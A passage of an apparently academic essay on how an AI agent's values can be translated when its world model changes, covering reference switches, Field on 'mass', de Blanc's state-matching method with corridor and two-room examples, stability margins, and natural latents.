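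This seems to me the best available answer to the counting problem, but it allows gradual drift only if no reference switches. If 30 of the caretaker's eel beliefs mention fish and the reference of "fish" switches, all 30 get new truth conditions, and the similarity falls from 39 in 40 to 9 in 40 in a single update.

Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, also argue that a measure of similarity wouldn't be much use for explaining action. Things are always similar in some respect, and which respect it is can matter a great deal. Zircons resemble diamonds, but people who want diamonds don't want zircons. A landscape with a tiger in it may look very much like the same landscape without one, but the two call for different actions.

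This objection is particularly serious for a utility function. Let V(c) be the score the caretaker gives a particular lake when its concept has content c, and let d(c, c′) be the distance between two contents. Small changes of content are safe for its values if there is a modest number K such that

|V(c) − V(c′)| ≤ K · d(c, c′).

A change that a measure of similarity counts as small can still change the agent's scores a lot. Moving the edge of the lake one metre upstream may add one fish, or 200 if that metre includes a pool where 200 fish gather. The programmers would need to know both how large a change of content was and how the agent's scores respond to it.

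### Comparing the shape of two spaces

The philosopher Paul Churchland proposed a way to measure the similarity of concepts without counting beliefs. He treated a concept as a position in a space whose dimensions are properties, so concepts are similar if their positions are close. A space for faces might include a dimension for nose width, and Churchland guessed that ours has at least twenty dimensions. Fodor and Lepore objected that this only works within one space. To compare two minds, one would first have to know that their dimensions mean the same thing, which again raises the problem of deciding when content is identical.

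Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, responded by comparing distances instead of dimensions. They showed two neural networks the same m stimuli and recorded how the hidden units, the ones between input and output, responded to each. Each response is a point in that network's space. They measured the distance between every pair of points within each network, then calculated the correlation between the two lists of m(m − 1)/2 distances. The method works even if the networks have different numbers of hidden units, and it doesn't require knowing what the dimensions mean. Shifting, rotating, reflecting or rescaling either space doesn't change the result.

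They tested the method on small networks that learned to sort colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. The samples came in four encodings, which stood in for species with different senses. Networks with the same encoding but different random starting weights had correlations above 0.87. For three of the four encodings, correlations between networks with different encodings were still above 0.8. Two of those three encodings were almost perfectly correlated before training, so their agreement isn't surprising, but the third had a correlation of only about 0.6 with them at the start.

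In a second experiment, Laakso and Cottrell varied the number of hidden units from 1 to 10. Networks with only one or two failed to learn the task. Among the rest, networks with the same encoding had an average correlation of 0.934. But when one network received measurements of the light and the other received little more than the sample's number in a list sorted by colour, the correlation was only about 0.3. Learning the same task therefore didn't guarantee a similar space, though they attribute the low correlation mostly to shorter training.

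Churchland thought this result answered the objection decisively. Fodor and Lepore replied that it compares brain states, and that a further argument is needed to show that similar brain states have similar contents. They also imagined two people who agree about how hard, dark and heavy rocks are, one of whom also thinks that rocks are more animate than turtles. The first person's space fits inside the second's, but their concepts of a rock don't seem very similar. This example works better against Churchland's idea of fitting one space inside another than against the correlation method. Laakso and Cottrell measure distances across the whole space, so believing that rocks are animate could move rocks away from their old neighbours and lower the correlation.

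Because the method matches concepts through stimuli, the caretaker's programmers wouldn't have to decide whether "fish" still meant the same thing before comparing the old and new models. They could show both models the same 100 photographs and compare the 4,950 distances between pairs of photographs. But each photograph takes part in only 99 of those distances, or 2 percent. If the new model moved one photographed eel from among the fish to among the snakes, the correlation might hardly change, even though the move would matter a great deal to an agent that values eels and not snakes.

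Reflection causes a different problem. Suppose the old utility function measures an animal's health along one dimension, and the new model reverses that dimension. The correlation is still 1, but the old function, applied unchanged, now ranks sick animals above healthy ones. So a high correlation suggests that a good translation exists, but doesn't provide it.

Researchers have since developed many other, competing methods for comparing neural systems, and The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics*, which describes them, calls for agreement on core principles. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues showed that representational similarity analysis, which also compares the geometry of responses, can lead to wrong conclusions about the mechanisms that produce those responses. Fodor and Lepore were therefore wrong to suggest that nobody could compare spaces of different dimensions, but their doubt about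 what such comparisons measure remains reasonable.

### Reference by the weightiest beliefs

Switches need a different kind of account, in which the speaker's beliefs determine which of several separate candidates a term refers to. Under the rule of charity in the philosophy of language, which N. L. Wilson proposed in 1959, a term refers to whatever makes most of the speaker's beliefs true. Jackman's version weights the beliefs, so that making a central belief false counts against a candidate more than making a marginal one false. Papineau suggests something similar for scientific terms, scoring each candidate by the assumptions it satisfies and giving more weight to the more important ones.

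Suppose the caretaker has five beliefs about fish. The photographs show perch and eels from the lake, and the yearly survey counts every animal in the lake and nothing outside it.

| The caretaker's belief | Weight | True of gilled animals? | True of animals living in the lake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The animals in the photographs are fish | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Some fish eat insects | 2 | Yes | Yes |
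| All fish have gills | 2 | Yes | No |
| Water snakes are not fish | 2 | Yes | No |
| The yearly survey counts every fish | 3 | No | Yes |
| Total weight of true beliefs | | 11 | 10 |

Under the principle of charity, "fish" refers to gilled animals, which score 11 points against 10 for the animals living in the lake. If the caretaker drops its belief that some fish eat insects, which has weight 2, both candidates lose 2 points and gilled animals still win, by 9 to 8. If it instead learns that its gill sensor was faulty and drops the belief that all fish have gills, which also has weight 2, only gilled animals lose points. They fall to 9, and "fish" now refers to the animals living in the lake, which still have 10.

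If the lake has 340 healthy gilled animals and 60 healthy water snakes, its correct score has risen from 340 to 400. The caretaker may not notice, because it still believes that water snakes aren't fish and so counts 340. Under the principle of charity, that belief used to be true and is now false. The caretaker's behaviour will change only if something leads it to correct the mistake, possibly long after the update that caused the switch.

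A reference is more secure when the margin between the candidates' scores is larger. Let wᵢ be the weight of belief i, and let gᵢ and lᵢ be 1 or 0 depending on whether the belief is true of gilled animals and of lake animals. The margin is Σ wᵢ(gᵢ − lᵢ), which here is 2 + 2 − 3 = 1. Beliefs that are true of both candidates cancel out. Dropping beliefs with a total weight below the margin can never cause a switch. Replacing a belief with its opposite can reduce the margin by twice as much as dropping it, since one candidate loses the points and the other gains them. If the caretaker came to believe that not all fish have gills, gilled animals would score 9 and lake animals 12.

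The weight of the gill belief might also fall gradually as the agent loses confidence in it. With weight w, the score is 9 + w to 10, so the reference switches at w = 1. A fall from 2 to 1.01 leaves the reference unchanged, but a further fall to 0.99 changes it completely. Counting changed beliefs, bits of evidence or differences in prediction would not predict the switch, because none of these measures depends on the margin between the two scores.

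Real margins are probably much wider. Jackman points out that we rarely state many of our most central beliefs, such as the assumption that we mean the same by "lizard" as most zoologists do. If the caretaker had a similar belief about "fish", with a weight of 10, and zoologists meant gilled animals by the word, gilled animals would lead by 21 to 10. The caretaker could then drop its beliefs about gills and water snakes without any change of reference.

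Central beliefs also help explain why "eel" doesn't cover water snakes, even though the caretaker regularly mistakes them for eels at night. Under the principle of charity, making those mistaken beliefs true would count in favor of letting "eel" cover both animals, but doing so would make the more central belief that all eels are fish false. Jackman therefore expects changes in a few beliefs to alter reference only rarely, but allows that enough changes in unimportant beliefs could eventually alter it.

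Nobody could assign the weights in the table with any confidence. Papineau argues that this kind of imprecision is usually harmless, because a term can have a definite reference even if nothing settles exactly which assumptions define it. Gilled animals score highest in the table whenever the gill and snake beliefs together outweigh the survey belief. The imprecision matters only if different reasonable weights give different winners, or if it is unclear whether any candidate scores high enough.

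In a sudden switch, a term may end up referring to nothing. Scientists once wrongly took both electricity and caloric, the supposed substance of heat, to be fluids. They later said that electricity exists and caloric doesn't. Papineau doubts that anything made this verdict more correct than the reverse, and suggests that it depended on whether the scientists involved wanted to continue an existing tradition or break with it. An agent that valued caloric would have lost its goal, while one that valued electricity would have kept it, for reasons that had little to do with heat or electricity.

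These switches also require that the agent's current beliefs determine what its terms refer to. On the account Papineau takes from Frank Ramsey, Rudolf Carnap and David Lewis, a term can keep its definition after people stop believing the theory that supplied it. We can still use "phlogiston" in its old sense to say that there is no phlogiston. Programmers could similarly fix the caretaker's five statements as the definition of "fish", so that the word refers to whichever candidate actually fits them best. The agent could then lose its belief about gills without changing the score of 11 to 10. But mistakes in the definition would also stay. If a fixed definition of "eel" gave great weight to breeding in the mud, the agent would keep that definition even after learning how eels really breed.

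### An agent that valued mass

Sometimes neither candidate wins. Hartry Field's *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973) concerns such a case, the word "mass" as physicists used it before relativity. Relativity has two quantities that could be what they meant. A body's rest mass, m, is the same however fast it moves. Its relativistic mass is γm, where

γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²),

v is the body's speed and c is the speed of light. As the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises Field's view, the Newtonian word doesn't refer determinately to either quantity but partially refers to both.

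Relativistic mass and rest mass each fit some Newtonian beliefs about mass and not others. Newtonians believed that momentum is mass times velocity. *Origins of Mass* (2012) gives the relativistic formula as γmv, so this belief is true of relativistic mass but not rest mass. They also believed that a body's mass doesn't depend on its speed, which is true only of rest mass. And they believed that the mass of a whole is the sum of the masses of its parts. *Mass Additivity and A Priori Entailment* (2015) explains that this holds for relativistic mass but not for rest mass. Newtonians had no reason to decide which of these beliefs mattered most, because they thought all of them were true.

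*Mass Additivity and A Priori Entailment* takes Newton's word "mass" to refer to rest mass, and follows Einstein and most contemporary physicists in rejecting relativistic mass. If that is right, an agent that valued mass before learning relativity valued rest mass all along and has only corrected some mistakes about it. But current usage is weak evidence about Newton's usage, which rest mass fits imperfectly. Newton defined mass as the quantity of matter, whereas Okun writes in *Photons, Clocks, Gravity and the Concept of Mass* that mass in the modern sense measures neither the amount of matter nor inertia. According to Papineau, relativity showed that the reference of "mass" was indeterminate, so physicists had to refine its definition.

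For most purposes, an agent that valued mass could ignore whether it meant rest mass or relativistic mass. Relativistic mass exceeds rest mass by a fraction γ − 1, which at low speeds is about v²/2c². For a one-tonne load on an airliner flying at 250 metres a second, the difference is less than a millionth of a gram. It reaches 1 percent at about 14 percent of the speed of light, or 42,000 kilometres a second, and relativistic mass is double rest mass at about 87 percent of the speed of light.

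The speed at which the choice between rest mass and relativistic mass matters also depends on the agent's options. Suppose the agent can have either a block at rest or a moving block, and the block at rest has a fraction ε more rest mass. An agent that values rest mass always takes the block at rest, but one that values relativistic mass takes the moving block once γ exceeds 1 + ε, which for small ε happens at a speed of about c√(2ε). That is again about 14 percent of the speed of light if the blocks differ by 1 percent, and about 420 kilometres a second if they differ by one part in a million.

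An agent that tries to maximise mass may also bring about the unusual cases itself. If it values relativistic mass, it can raise its score without limit by accelerating things. Speed is relative to an observer, and *Origins of Mass* points out that both Newtonian and relativistic physics treat the descriptions of observers in steady relative motion as equally valid. So the agent might even raise the mass of everything else, as measured from where it is, by speeding itself up. The programmers surely wanted more material and not a faster agent, which seems a good reason for them to prefer rest mass, but that reason comes from their purposes rather than from Newtonian physics.

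One might try to avoid the problem by restricting the agent's goal to slow bodies. This would keep the old goal where the old theory worked, but it would leave fast bodies without a score. Rivat, in *How theoretical terms effectively refer*, proposes a related restriction, on which a term refers only if one can specify its referent within the range where the theory is accurate. Low speed isn't enough to make the old theory accurate, however. According to *Origins of Mass*, nuclear reactions fail to conserve mass even when all the bodies move slowly. When deuterium and tritium fuse into helium and a neutron, the products have less rest mass than the fuel, and Physics Today's *Whence the Force of F = ma?* gives the difference as 17.6 MeV. That is nearly 0.4 percent of the fuel's mass.

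An agent that added up the rest masses of separate particles would therefore object to a fusion reactor. An agent that added up relativistic masses would not, as long as it included the energy released. An agent that valued the rest mass of the reactor and its surroundings as a whole would not object either, because, as Okun notes, the mass of a system is conserved. So an agent that chooses rest mass must still choose between the mass of the whole and the sum of its parts' masses. A Newtonian agent never faced this choice because it expected the two totals to agree.

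Since the old theory doesn't settle the matter, the agent could average the candidates, as in the probabilistic translation described earlier for eels at sea. Suppose it must choose between a 1 kg block at rest and a 0.6 kg block moving at 90 percent of the speed of light, whose relativistic mass is about 1.38 kg. With equal weights, the moving block scores 0.99 and the block at rest scores 1, so the agent narrowly prefers the block at rest. If relativistic mass gets more than about 52 percent of the weight, the preference reverses. On Field's view, it is hard to justify any particular weights, because there is no hidden fact about what "mass" meant that the probabilities could describe.

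Averaging does have one advantage over picking a single candidate. Because the weights can vary continuously, the agent's scores can change gradually where its reference would otherwise have to jump. Its choice between the blocks still switches abruptly at 52 percent, but their scores are almost equal there, so the agent loses almost nothing by its own standard whichever it takes. If it had switched outright from rest mass to relativistic mass, the moving block's score would have jumped from 0.6 to 1.38.

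A more cautious agent could prefer one option to another only when every candidate for "mass" gives the same ranking, and ask its programmers about the rest. It would rank most ordinary choices between slow objects as before, but would have to ask about fusion reactors. Papineau can treat the choice of definition as a matter of convenience, since physicists can state the same facts whichever quantity they call "mass". But the programmers' answer would determine what the agent builds, so they would have to consider what they wanted the mass for.

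## Translating values by matching predictions

When an old term such as "mass" fits a new theory imperfectly, an agent can ask its programmers what they wanted. De Blanc looked for a procedure that would choose the translation without asking them, using only the two models' predictions. The procedure gives a sensible answer in the one case de Blanc tested. In other cases, though, changing two estimates by two percentage points moves everything the agent values from one place to another.

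### Models as tables of probabilities

The procedure applies to finite state models, which have a fixed list of hidden states that the agent can't observe directly. At each step the agent takes an action, and the model moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the action and the previous state. The agent then gets a sensor reading, whose probability depends only on the new state.

The model stores these probabilities in matrices. Each action x has a transition matrix Tˣ, whose column j gives the probability of each next state if the agent takes action x in state j. A single sensor matrix A gives, in column j, the probability of each reading in state j. A model with n states, m actions and s possible readings therefore has m matrices of size n × n and one of size s × n. De Blanc assumes that the actions and possible readings stay the same when the model changes.

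In de Blanc's test case, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, and it stays where it is if it tries to go past an end. Its sensor shows whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. In Tᴿ, the matrix for moving right, the column for cell 2 is (0, 0, 1, 0) because a step right from cell 2 always leads to cell 3. The sensor columns for cells 2 and 3 are identical, so the agent can only tell these cells apart by moving.

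### What counts as a good match

De Blanc sets three requirements for the translation φ from new states to old ones:

1. It should depend only on the structure of the two models, and not on how anyone has labelled their states.
2. If the models are isomorphic, which means that relabelling the states of one turns it into the other, φ should be an isomorphism, that is, a relabelling that does this.
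3. If the models are nearly isomorphic, φ should be nearly an isomorphism.

De Blanc admits that the requirement about isomorphic models may look irrelevant, since no agent needs to replace its model with a relabelled copy. The requirement about nearly isomorphic models matters more because it covers real updates. Two models of the same world should both resemble that world, and therefore resemble each other.

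To measure how close φ is to an isomorphism, de Blanc adds a map in the other direction and calls it φ⁻¹, although it may not undo φ exactly. If there are n₀ old states and n₁ new ones, φ is an n₀ × n₁ matrix and φ⁻¹ is n₁ × n₀. Every column in both matrices is a probability distribution.

The maps are good if each model can simulate the other, an idea de Blanc takes from bisimulation in computer science. To predict what action x does in the new model, one can translate the current state into the old model, apply the action there and translate the result back. The product φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ represents these steps and should be close to T₁ˣ. In the other direction, φT₁ˣφ⁻¹ should be close to T₀ˣ. Sensor readings need only one translation, because both models use the same readings, so A₀φ should be close to A₁, and A₁φ⁻¹ should be close to A₀.

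Let D(P‖Q) be the sum of the KL divergences between matching columns of P and Q. The method chooses the φ and φ⁻¹ that minimise

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹).

The sensor terms here follow the description in the paper's text. The paper's printed formula instead puts both maps into each sensor term, where the matrix sizes don't match. The totals below use natural logarithms, so they are in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

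In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, an online discussion of the paper, one reader asked why de Blanc had chosen KL divergence and whether its asymmetry would affect how an agent changed models. The asymmetry matters little here because the total includes comparisons in both directions. Swapping the two models, and φ with φ⁻¹, gives the same four parts in a different order, so an agent that adopted a new model and later went back to the old one would choose between the same pairs of maps.

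More awkwardly, KL divergence becomes infinite when the approximation rules out something that can happen. Suppose the new model keeps the four cells but gives every move a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing. Matching each cell with itself now gives an infinite total, because the old model doesn't allow moves to fail. But if φ⁻¹ also gives each neighbouring cell a probability of one in a thousand, the total falls to a few hundredths of a nat. The best map is therefore still nearly an isomorphism, as de Blanc required.

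### A corridor with one more cell

De Blanc's agent wants to stand at the right end of a corridor that it believes has four cells. It then discovers that the corridor has five. De Blanc thinks the agent should still stand at the right end. One could perhaps argue for the cell next to it, since the corridor is longer than the agent expected, but any other answer would be counterintuitive.

De Blanc's program started with random maps and improved them by hill-climbing, which means making small changes and keeping those that help until none does. This can end at a local optimum, a map that beats its near neighbours but not every other map. The program found several of these. The best map from ten runs gave these probabilities:

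| | New cell 1 | New cell 2 | New cell 3 | New cell 4 | New cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old cell 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old cell 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The new right end maps to the old right end, so it gets a utility of 1 and every other cell gets 0. The new middle cell maps almost evenly to the two old middle cells.

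There is a reason the search splits the middle cell. Suppose φ sent it entirely to old cell 2. A step left from there leads to the old left end, which translates back to the new left end. But in the new model, a step left from the middle always leads to new cell 2. As long as the ends match exactly, the map gives this certain outcome a probability of zero, so its total is infinite. Sending the middle cell entirely to old cell 3 fails in the same way for a step right.

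A symmetric pair of maps does slightly better than the best of the ten runs. With the printed matrices, its total is about 6.79 nats, compared with about 6.88 for the best run. In one direction, the symmetric pair splits the middle cell exactly in half. In the other, it sends 71 percent of each inner cell to the new cell beside the nearer end and 29 percent to the middle. The difference doesn't matter for this agent, because both pairs send the right end to the right end.

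The method is less clearly suited to other goals. Suppose the agent wanted to be as far right as possible and scored the four cells 0, 1, 2 and 3. The five new cells would then score 0, 1, about 1.5, 2 and 3. A step at either end of the corridor would be worth twice as much as a step in the middle, although nothing about the new corridor suggests this. Most people would probably space the scores evenly, at 0, 0.75, 1.5, 2.25 and 3.

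De Blanc called the method ad hoc and said it is computationally intractable for large models. For example, if the caretaker's lake can hold up to 999 eels and up to 999 other fish, its model has a million states, and each transition matrix has a trillion entries. De Blanc also left open how to handle continuous models, time steps of different lengths, and new sensors or motors.

Later methods for matching structures still depend on repeated searches. *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* (2023) describes matching people's judgements of colour similarity with those of language models, without specifying which colours correspond. The result, like φ, is a matrix that can be read as probabilities of correspondence. The researchers also used random starting points to look for good local optima. If one start in five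 led to the best map, ten runs would all miss it about 11 percent of the time.

### Two rooms that change places

In the corridor example, no wrong translation fits nearly as well as the right one, because the corridor's two ends give different readings. An invented example shows what can happen when two states are nearly alike.

An agent's world has two rooms and one action, which always takes the agent to the other room. The agent's utility is 1 in the first room and 0 in the second. It estimates that its light sensor reads "bright" with probability 0.51 in the first room and 0.49 in the second, and otherwise reads "dark". After collecting more data, it swaps the two estimates.

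Keeping the rooms matched as before reproduces the transitions perfectly, since the action still swaps the rooms. The readings are slightly off. Each column has a divergence of

0.49 ln(0.49/0.51) + 0.51 ln(0.51/0.49) ≈ 0.0008 nats,

and there are four such columns, two for each direction of translation. The total is about 0.0032 nats. Exchanging the rooms also reproduces the transitions perfectly, because a swap is still a swap when the rooms trade names. It reproduces the readings perfectly too, so its total is zero. De Blanc's method therefore exchanges the rooms, and the agent now gives the first room a utility of 0 and the second a utility of 1.

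This doesn't violate the requirement that nearly isomorphic models should get a nearly isomorphic map. The exchange is an exact isomorphism, since relabelling the rooms turns one model into the other. The map only has to be close to some isomorphism, not necessarily the one that matches each room with itself.

Replacing KL divergence with another measure wouldn't help. The old and new models are isomorphic, and the only isomorphism between them exchanges the rooms, because mapping each room to itself gets the readings wrong. Any procedure that meets de Blanc's requirement for isomorphic models must therefore exchange the rooms. A procedure could avoid this only by using the fact that the agent has been calling the same room "the first room" all along, which the requirement to ignore labels rules out.

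Under this method, the goal in effect becomes standing in the brighter room, because only brightness distinguishes the rooms in the model. That may be what the programmers meant, but if they chose the first room because their equipment is there, a tiny change in the estimated lighting has made the agent abandon its goal.

Sampling error alone could produce such a change. If the true probabilities are 0.51 and 0.49 and the agent takes 1,000 readings in each room, its estimates will be in the wrong order almost one time in five. An agent that always used its latest estimates could swap the rooms and later swap them back, even though nothing in the world had changed.

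De Blanc expected that in practice an agent would assign probabilities to many models, and that the programmers' utility function would be translated to all of them before the agent was turned on. This would make the reversal gradual. Suppose the agent is 70 percent sure that the first room is brighter. It then gives that room an expected utility of 0.7 and the other room 0.3, and it updates these numbers as evidence comes in. But if the evidence eventually favours the second room, the agent still ends up preferring that room.

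### Why the best map can jump

Suppose the estimates in the two-room example change gradually. Let the new probability of a bright reading be 0.5 + d in the first room and 0.5 − d in the second, where d falls from 0.01 to −0.01. For numbers this small, the totals are very nearly

keeping the rooms: 8(d − 0.01)²
exchanging them: 8(d + 0.01)².

At the start, the map that keeps the rooms has a total of zero. As d falls, its total rises and the total for the map that exchanges them falls, until both reach 0.0008 at d = 0. After that, exchanging them is better. The lowest total rises and falls smoothly, from zero to 0.0008 and back, but the best map changes completely at d = 0.

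Berge's maximum theorem, which *Introduction to Bilevel Optimization* (Salas, 2025) states for minimisation, describes this pattern in general. Suppose a score depends continuously on a parameter and a choice, and the available choices form a compact set (in spaces like these, one that is bounded and includes its edges) that varies continuously with the parameter. Then the best score also varies continuously. The set of best choices is only upper semicontinuous, so a small change in the parameter can eliminate some of the current best choices but can't produce a new one far from all of them.

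Salas gives a case in which someone picks a number y between 0 and 1 to minimise −xy. The best y is 0 when x is negative and 1 when x is positive, and every y is equally good when x = 0. The minimum of −xy is 0 for negative x and −x for positive x, so it changes continuously, but the best y jumps from 0 to 1 as x rises past zero.

The theorem also implies that if there is only one best map, all the best maps for a slightly different model are close to it. A jump can only happen at a tie between maps that are far apart, like the one at d = 0.

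Cotrina, Fierro and López (2026), in *Sequential Stability of the Value Function and the Solution Mapping*, extend this kind of result to cases where the score function and the set of choices are approximations, for example because of measurement error or rounding. They give conditions under which the approximate best scores converge to the true one and any limit of the approximate best choices is a true best choice. An agent that estimates its models from data is working with such approximations. Better estimates will lead it to one of the best maps, but if several maps tie, it need not settle on the same one each time.

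De Blanc's total doesn't quite meet the theorem's conditions, because it can be infinite. Mixing a small amount of the uniform distribution into every prediction would fix this, since no probability would then be zero. A more serious limit is that the theorem only compares models with the same number of states. When the corridor gains a cell, φ gains a column, and there is no continuous path from the old problem to the new one.

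The jump in the two-room example also depends on how the agent searches. A map that sends each room half to itself and half to the other has a total of about 2.77 nats, because it no longer predicts where the swap leads. This is more than 800 times the difference between keeping the rooms and exchanging them. Keeping them is therefore a local optimum, so an agent that hill-climbs from its old map would stay there and keep its values. An agent that started from random maps, as de Blanc's program did, would eventually find both optima and choose the exchange. A less thorough search would therefore protect this agent's values, but only by relying on the old labels.

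### How large a lead is safe

Programmers can check in advance whether an update could make the best map jump. Suppose there is a finite list of candidate maps, and the best one leads every rival by at least L, meaning that every rival's total is higher by L or more. Suppose also that an update changes each candidate's total by at most η. In the worst case, the winner's total rises by η and a rival's falls by η, which reduces the lead by 2η. The winner is therefore safe if

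L > 2η.

Before the update in the two-room example, the agent's model matches itself perfectly. Keeping the rooms has a total of 0 and exchanging them has a total of 0.0032, so L = 0.0032. The update changes both totals by 0.0032, so 2η is 0.0064, which is more than L, and the rule doesn't guarantee that keeping the rooms still wins. If the update had moved the estimates only to 0.508 and 0.492, the larger change would have been about 0.0006. Then 2η would have been about 0.0012, and keeping the rooms would have been sure to win.

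The rule is cautious because it assumes that the totals move in the worst possible directions. It needs a small adjustment when the maps form a continuum, because the best map then has neighbours with almost the same total. L should then be the best map's lead over every map more than some chosen distance from it. If L exceeds 2η, the new best map lies within that distance of the old one.

By a similar calculation, a map can win after an update only if its total under the old model was at most 2η above the best. *On the stability of solutions to random optimization problems under small perturbations* (2024) uses a related idea to show that, for large random problems, the solutions to slightly altered versions of a problem mostly lie close to near-optimal solutions of the original. They therefore can't be very varied if the near-optimal solutions aren't. For the agent, this suggests checking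 whether all the maps that predict almost as well as the best one give the valued states similar scores. If they do, a jump between them does little harm. The two rooms are a bad case because the two maps predict almost equally well but give opposite utilities.

### Near-symmetries and landmarks

Leads are small when a model has a near-symmetry, which is a relabelling of its states that leaves its matrices almost unchanged. For example, when we match a model with itself, the correct map might lead a map that swaps two states by only 0.0032 nats. With an exact symmetry, the lead is zero, and we can't use predictions to choose between the maps.

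Researchers who match networks (sets of points with links between them) have the same difficulty. *Graph matching based on similarities in structure and attributes* (2024) gives the example of matching a simple branched network with itself. An existing algorithm allows four solutions, two of which don't respect the network's structure. The paper proposes breaking the ties by adding random noise of about 10⁻¹⁰. Different random numbers can favour a different solution, which is harmless if any valid match will do. But if everything an agent valued were in one branch, the noise would determine what the agent tried to achieve.

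According to *Similarity-Guided Optimization Strategies for Approximate Network Symmetry Detection* (2026), even minor changes to a network's links can destroy all its exact symmetries. A model learned from data will therefore rarely have exact ties, but it may well have many near-ties. The paper also notes that a relabelling that moves only a few points can look almost symmetric because it leaves the rest unchanged. Likewise, a detailed model of the lake may have a million states, but exchanging two similar ones affects only the few predictions that involve them. So even a very detailed model can have a small lead where the agent's values depend on it.

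Aflalo, Bronstein and Kimmel (2014), in *Graph matching*, worked out how much noise a match can tolerate. They studied a fast method that first allows points to match partially, as de Blanc's φ does, and then rounds the result to a one-to-one match. They proved that it finds the best match if the disagreement between the two networks is below

δ²ε⁴ / (12 n^1.5),

where n is the number of points, and δ and ε measure how far the network is from the conditions that symmetry creates. For 100 points with δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, the limit is less than a trillionth, on a scale where the network's largest eigenvalue (a measure of its overall strength of connection) is 1. The limit is pessimistic, since it only says when success is certain. In tests on 1,000 random networks, every run within the limit succeeded, and failures became more common as the noise grew beyond it.

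They also showed how to deal with symmetric networks by supplying "seeds", or information about which points correspond. Very little such information would be enough for the two rooms. Suppose the agent can also hear a refrigerator, with probability 0.9 in the first room and 0.1 in the second, and that new data don't change these estimates. Exchanging the rooms would now produce a mismatch of about 7 nats, while the mismatch from keeping them would still be 0.0032, so small changes in the lighting could no longer reverse the agent's values.

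A landmark protects a valued state only if it distinguishes that state from others that could be mistaken for it. Suppose the caretaker's programmers want it to protect one of two fish species that look and behave almost alike. A marking that only one species has would increase the penalty for confusing them. Precise data about the weather or the shape of the lake would improve the model's predictions without increasing that penalty.

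Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, suggests using such information more directly. The programmers describe what they value with text, images or measurements, and the agent looks for structures in its learned model that fit the description. With a photograph, the agent could identify the valued room without having to match two whole models. If nothing in the new model fits the description, Hibbard acknowledges, the agent fails or has to keep looking. De Blanc's method, by contrast, always produces a map, but the map's total is a poor guide to whether it preserves the agent's goal. The corridor's map had a total of almost 7 nats and kept the goal, while exchanging the two rooms had a total of zero and reversed it.

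## Concepts defined as the smallest that predict

De Blanc's method compares whole models, so a change in any part of a model can affect the translation of everything the agent values. A concept would be safer if a few predictions were enough to define it, and if every model that made those predictions had to contain it in some form. The caretaker could then change its mind about where eels breed, or replace most of its model, and still find its old concept in the new model.

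*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves this under certain conditions. The theorem concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions with different models. It also applies to one agent before and after an update, as long as the update doesn't change the relevant predictions. But learning usually changes predictions at least a little, and the theorem doesn't work well when they change.

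### Two conditions on a concept

Suppose the caretaker has a camera at each end of the lake, and each camera photographs 1,000 passing fish. Call the two sets of photographs X₁ and X₂. If X₁ shows many eels, X₂ probably will too, because both depend on the share of eels among the lake's fish. In the caretaker's model, this share is a latent variable, a quantity that helps explain observations but is never directly observed itself.

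Wentworth and Lorell call a latent variable Λ natural over X₁ and X₂ if it meets two conditions. Mediation means that for someone who already knows Λ, seeing X₁ gives no further information about X₂:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).

The share of eels is a mediator if fish pass the cameras independently of one another. Redundancy means one can work out Λ from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone. The share of eels is nearly redundant, since a count of 1,000 fish usually gives it to within about three percentage points.

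The standard example of such a concept is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Any sizeable chunk of the gas is enough to measure the temperature, and two distant chunks have almost nothing else in common. This is encouraging for de Blanc's agent, which wanted to keep a region at a particular temperature and then switched to a model without atoms. If thermometers in different parts of the region give the same readings under both theories, temperature should have a counterpart in the new model even if atoms do not.

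### What every adequate model contains

The central theorem is that a mediator determines any redundant variable. Let Λ′ be a concept from the old model that the agent can compute from either set of observations, X₁ or X₂, so that Λ′ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂). Let Λ be whatever in the new model explains the connection between X₁ and X₂. Then Λ′ is a function of Λ.

For any fixed value of Λ, X₁ and X₂ are independent because Λ is a mediator, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. But these two quantities are always equal. Independent quantities can always be equal only if both are constant, so Λ′ has a single value for each value of Λ.

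The function from Λ to Λ′ translates the new model into the old one, and the proof shows how to compute it. For each state of the new model, the agent picks any observation X₁ that the state allows and applies f₁. Unlike in de Blanc's method, the agent doesn't have to search for the best map, and it can't end up with two equally good ones.

The theorem also holds approximately. Let ε_med be the mediation error, meaning the information that X₁ and X₂ still share once Λ is known, and let ε_red be the largest uncertainty about Λ′ that remains after seeing only one of them. Then the uncertainty about Λ′ for someone who knows Λ is at most

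ε_med + 2ε_red bits.

Wentworth and Lorell work through a case with a coin of unknown bias, and the same arithmetic applies to the lake. Suppose that before looking, the caretaker considers every share of eels from 0 to 100 percent equally likely. Its concept is whether most of the fish in the first 1,000 photographs are eels. The second 1,000 photographs nearly always give the same answer, leaving an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits. Mediation is exact here, so any new model that explains the connection between the cameras leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the answer. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from lakes where close to half the fish are eels.

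A natural latent is the smallest mediator, because every other mediator determines it and thus contains at least as much information. Two natural latents over the same observations determine each other, so they are the same up to relabelling. These facts depend only on the probabilities of X₁ and X₂, so a belief about where eels breed can affect the concept only by changing what the agent expects the cameras to show. Premise 3 of the holist argument, that any change in the model changes every concept, is false for concepts of this kind.

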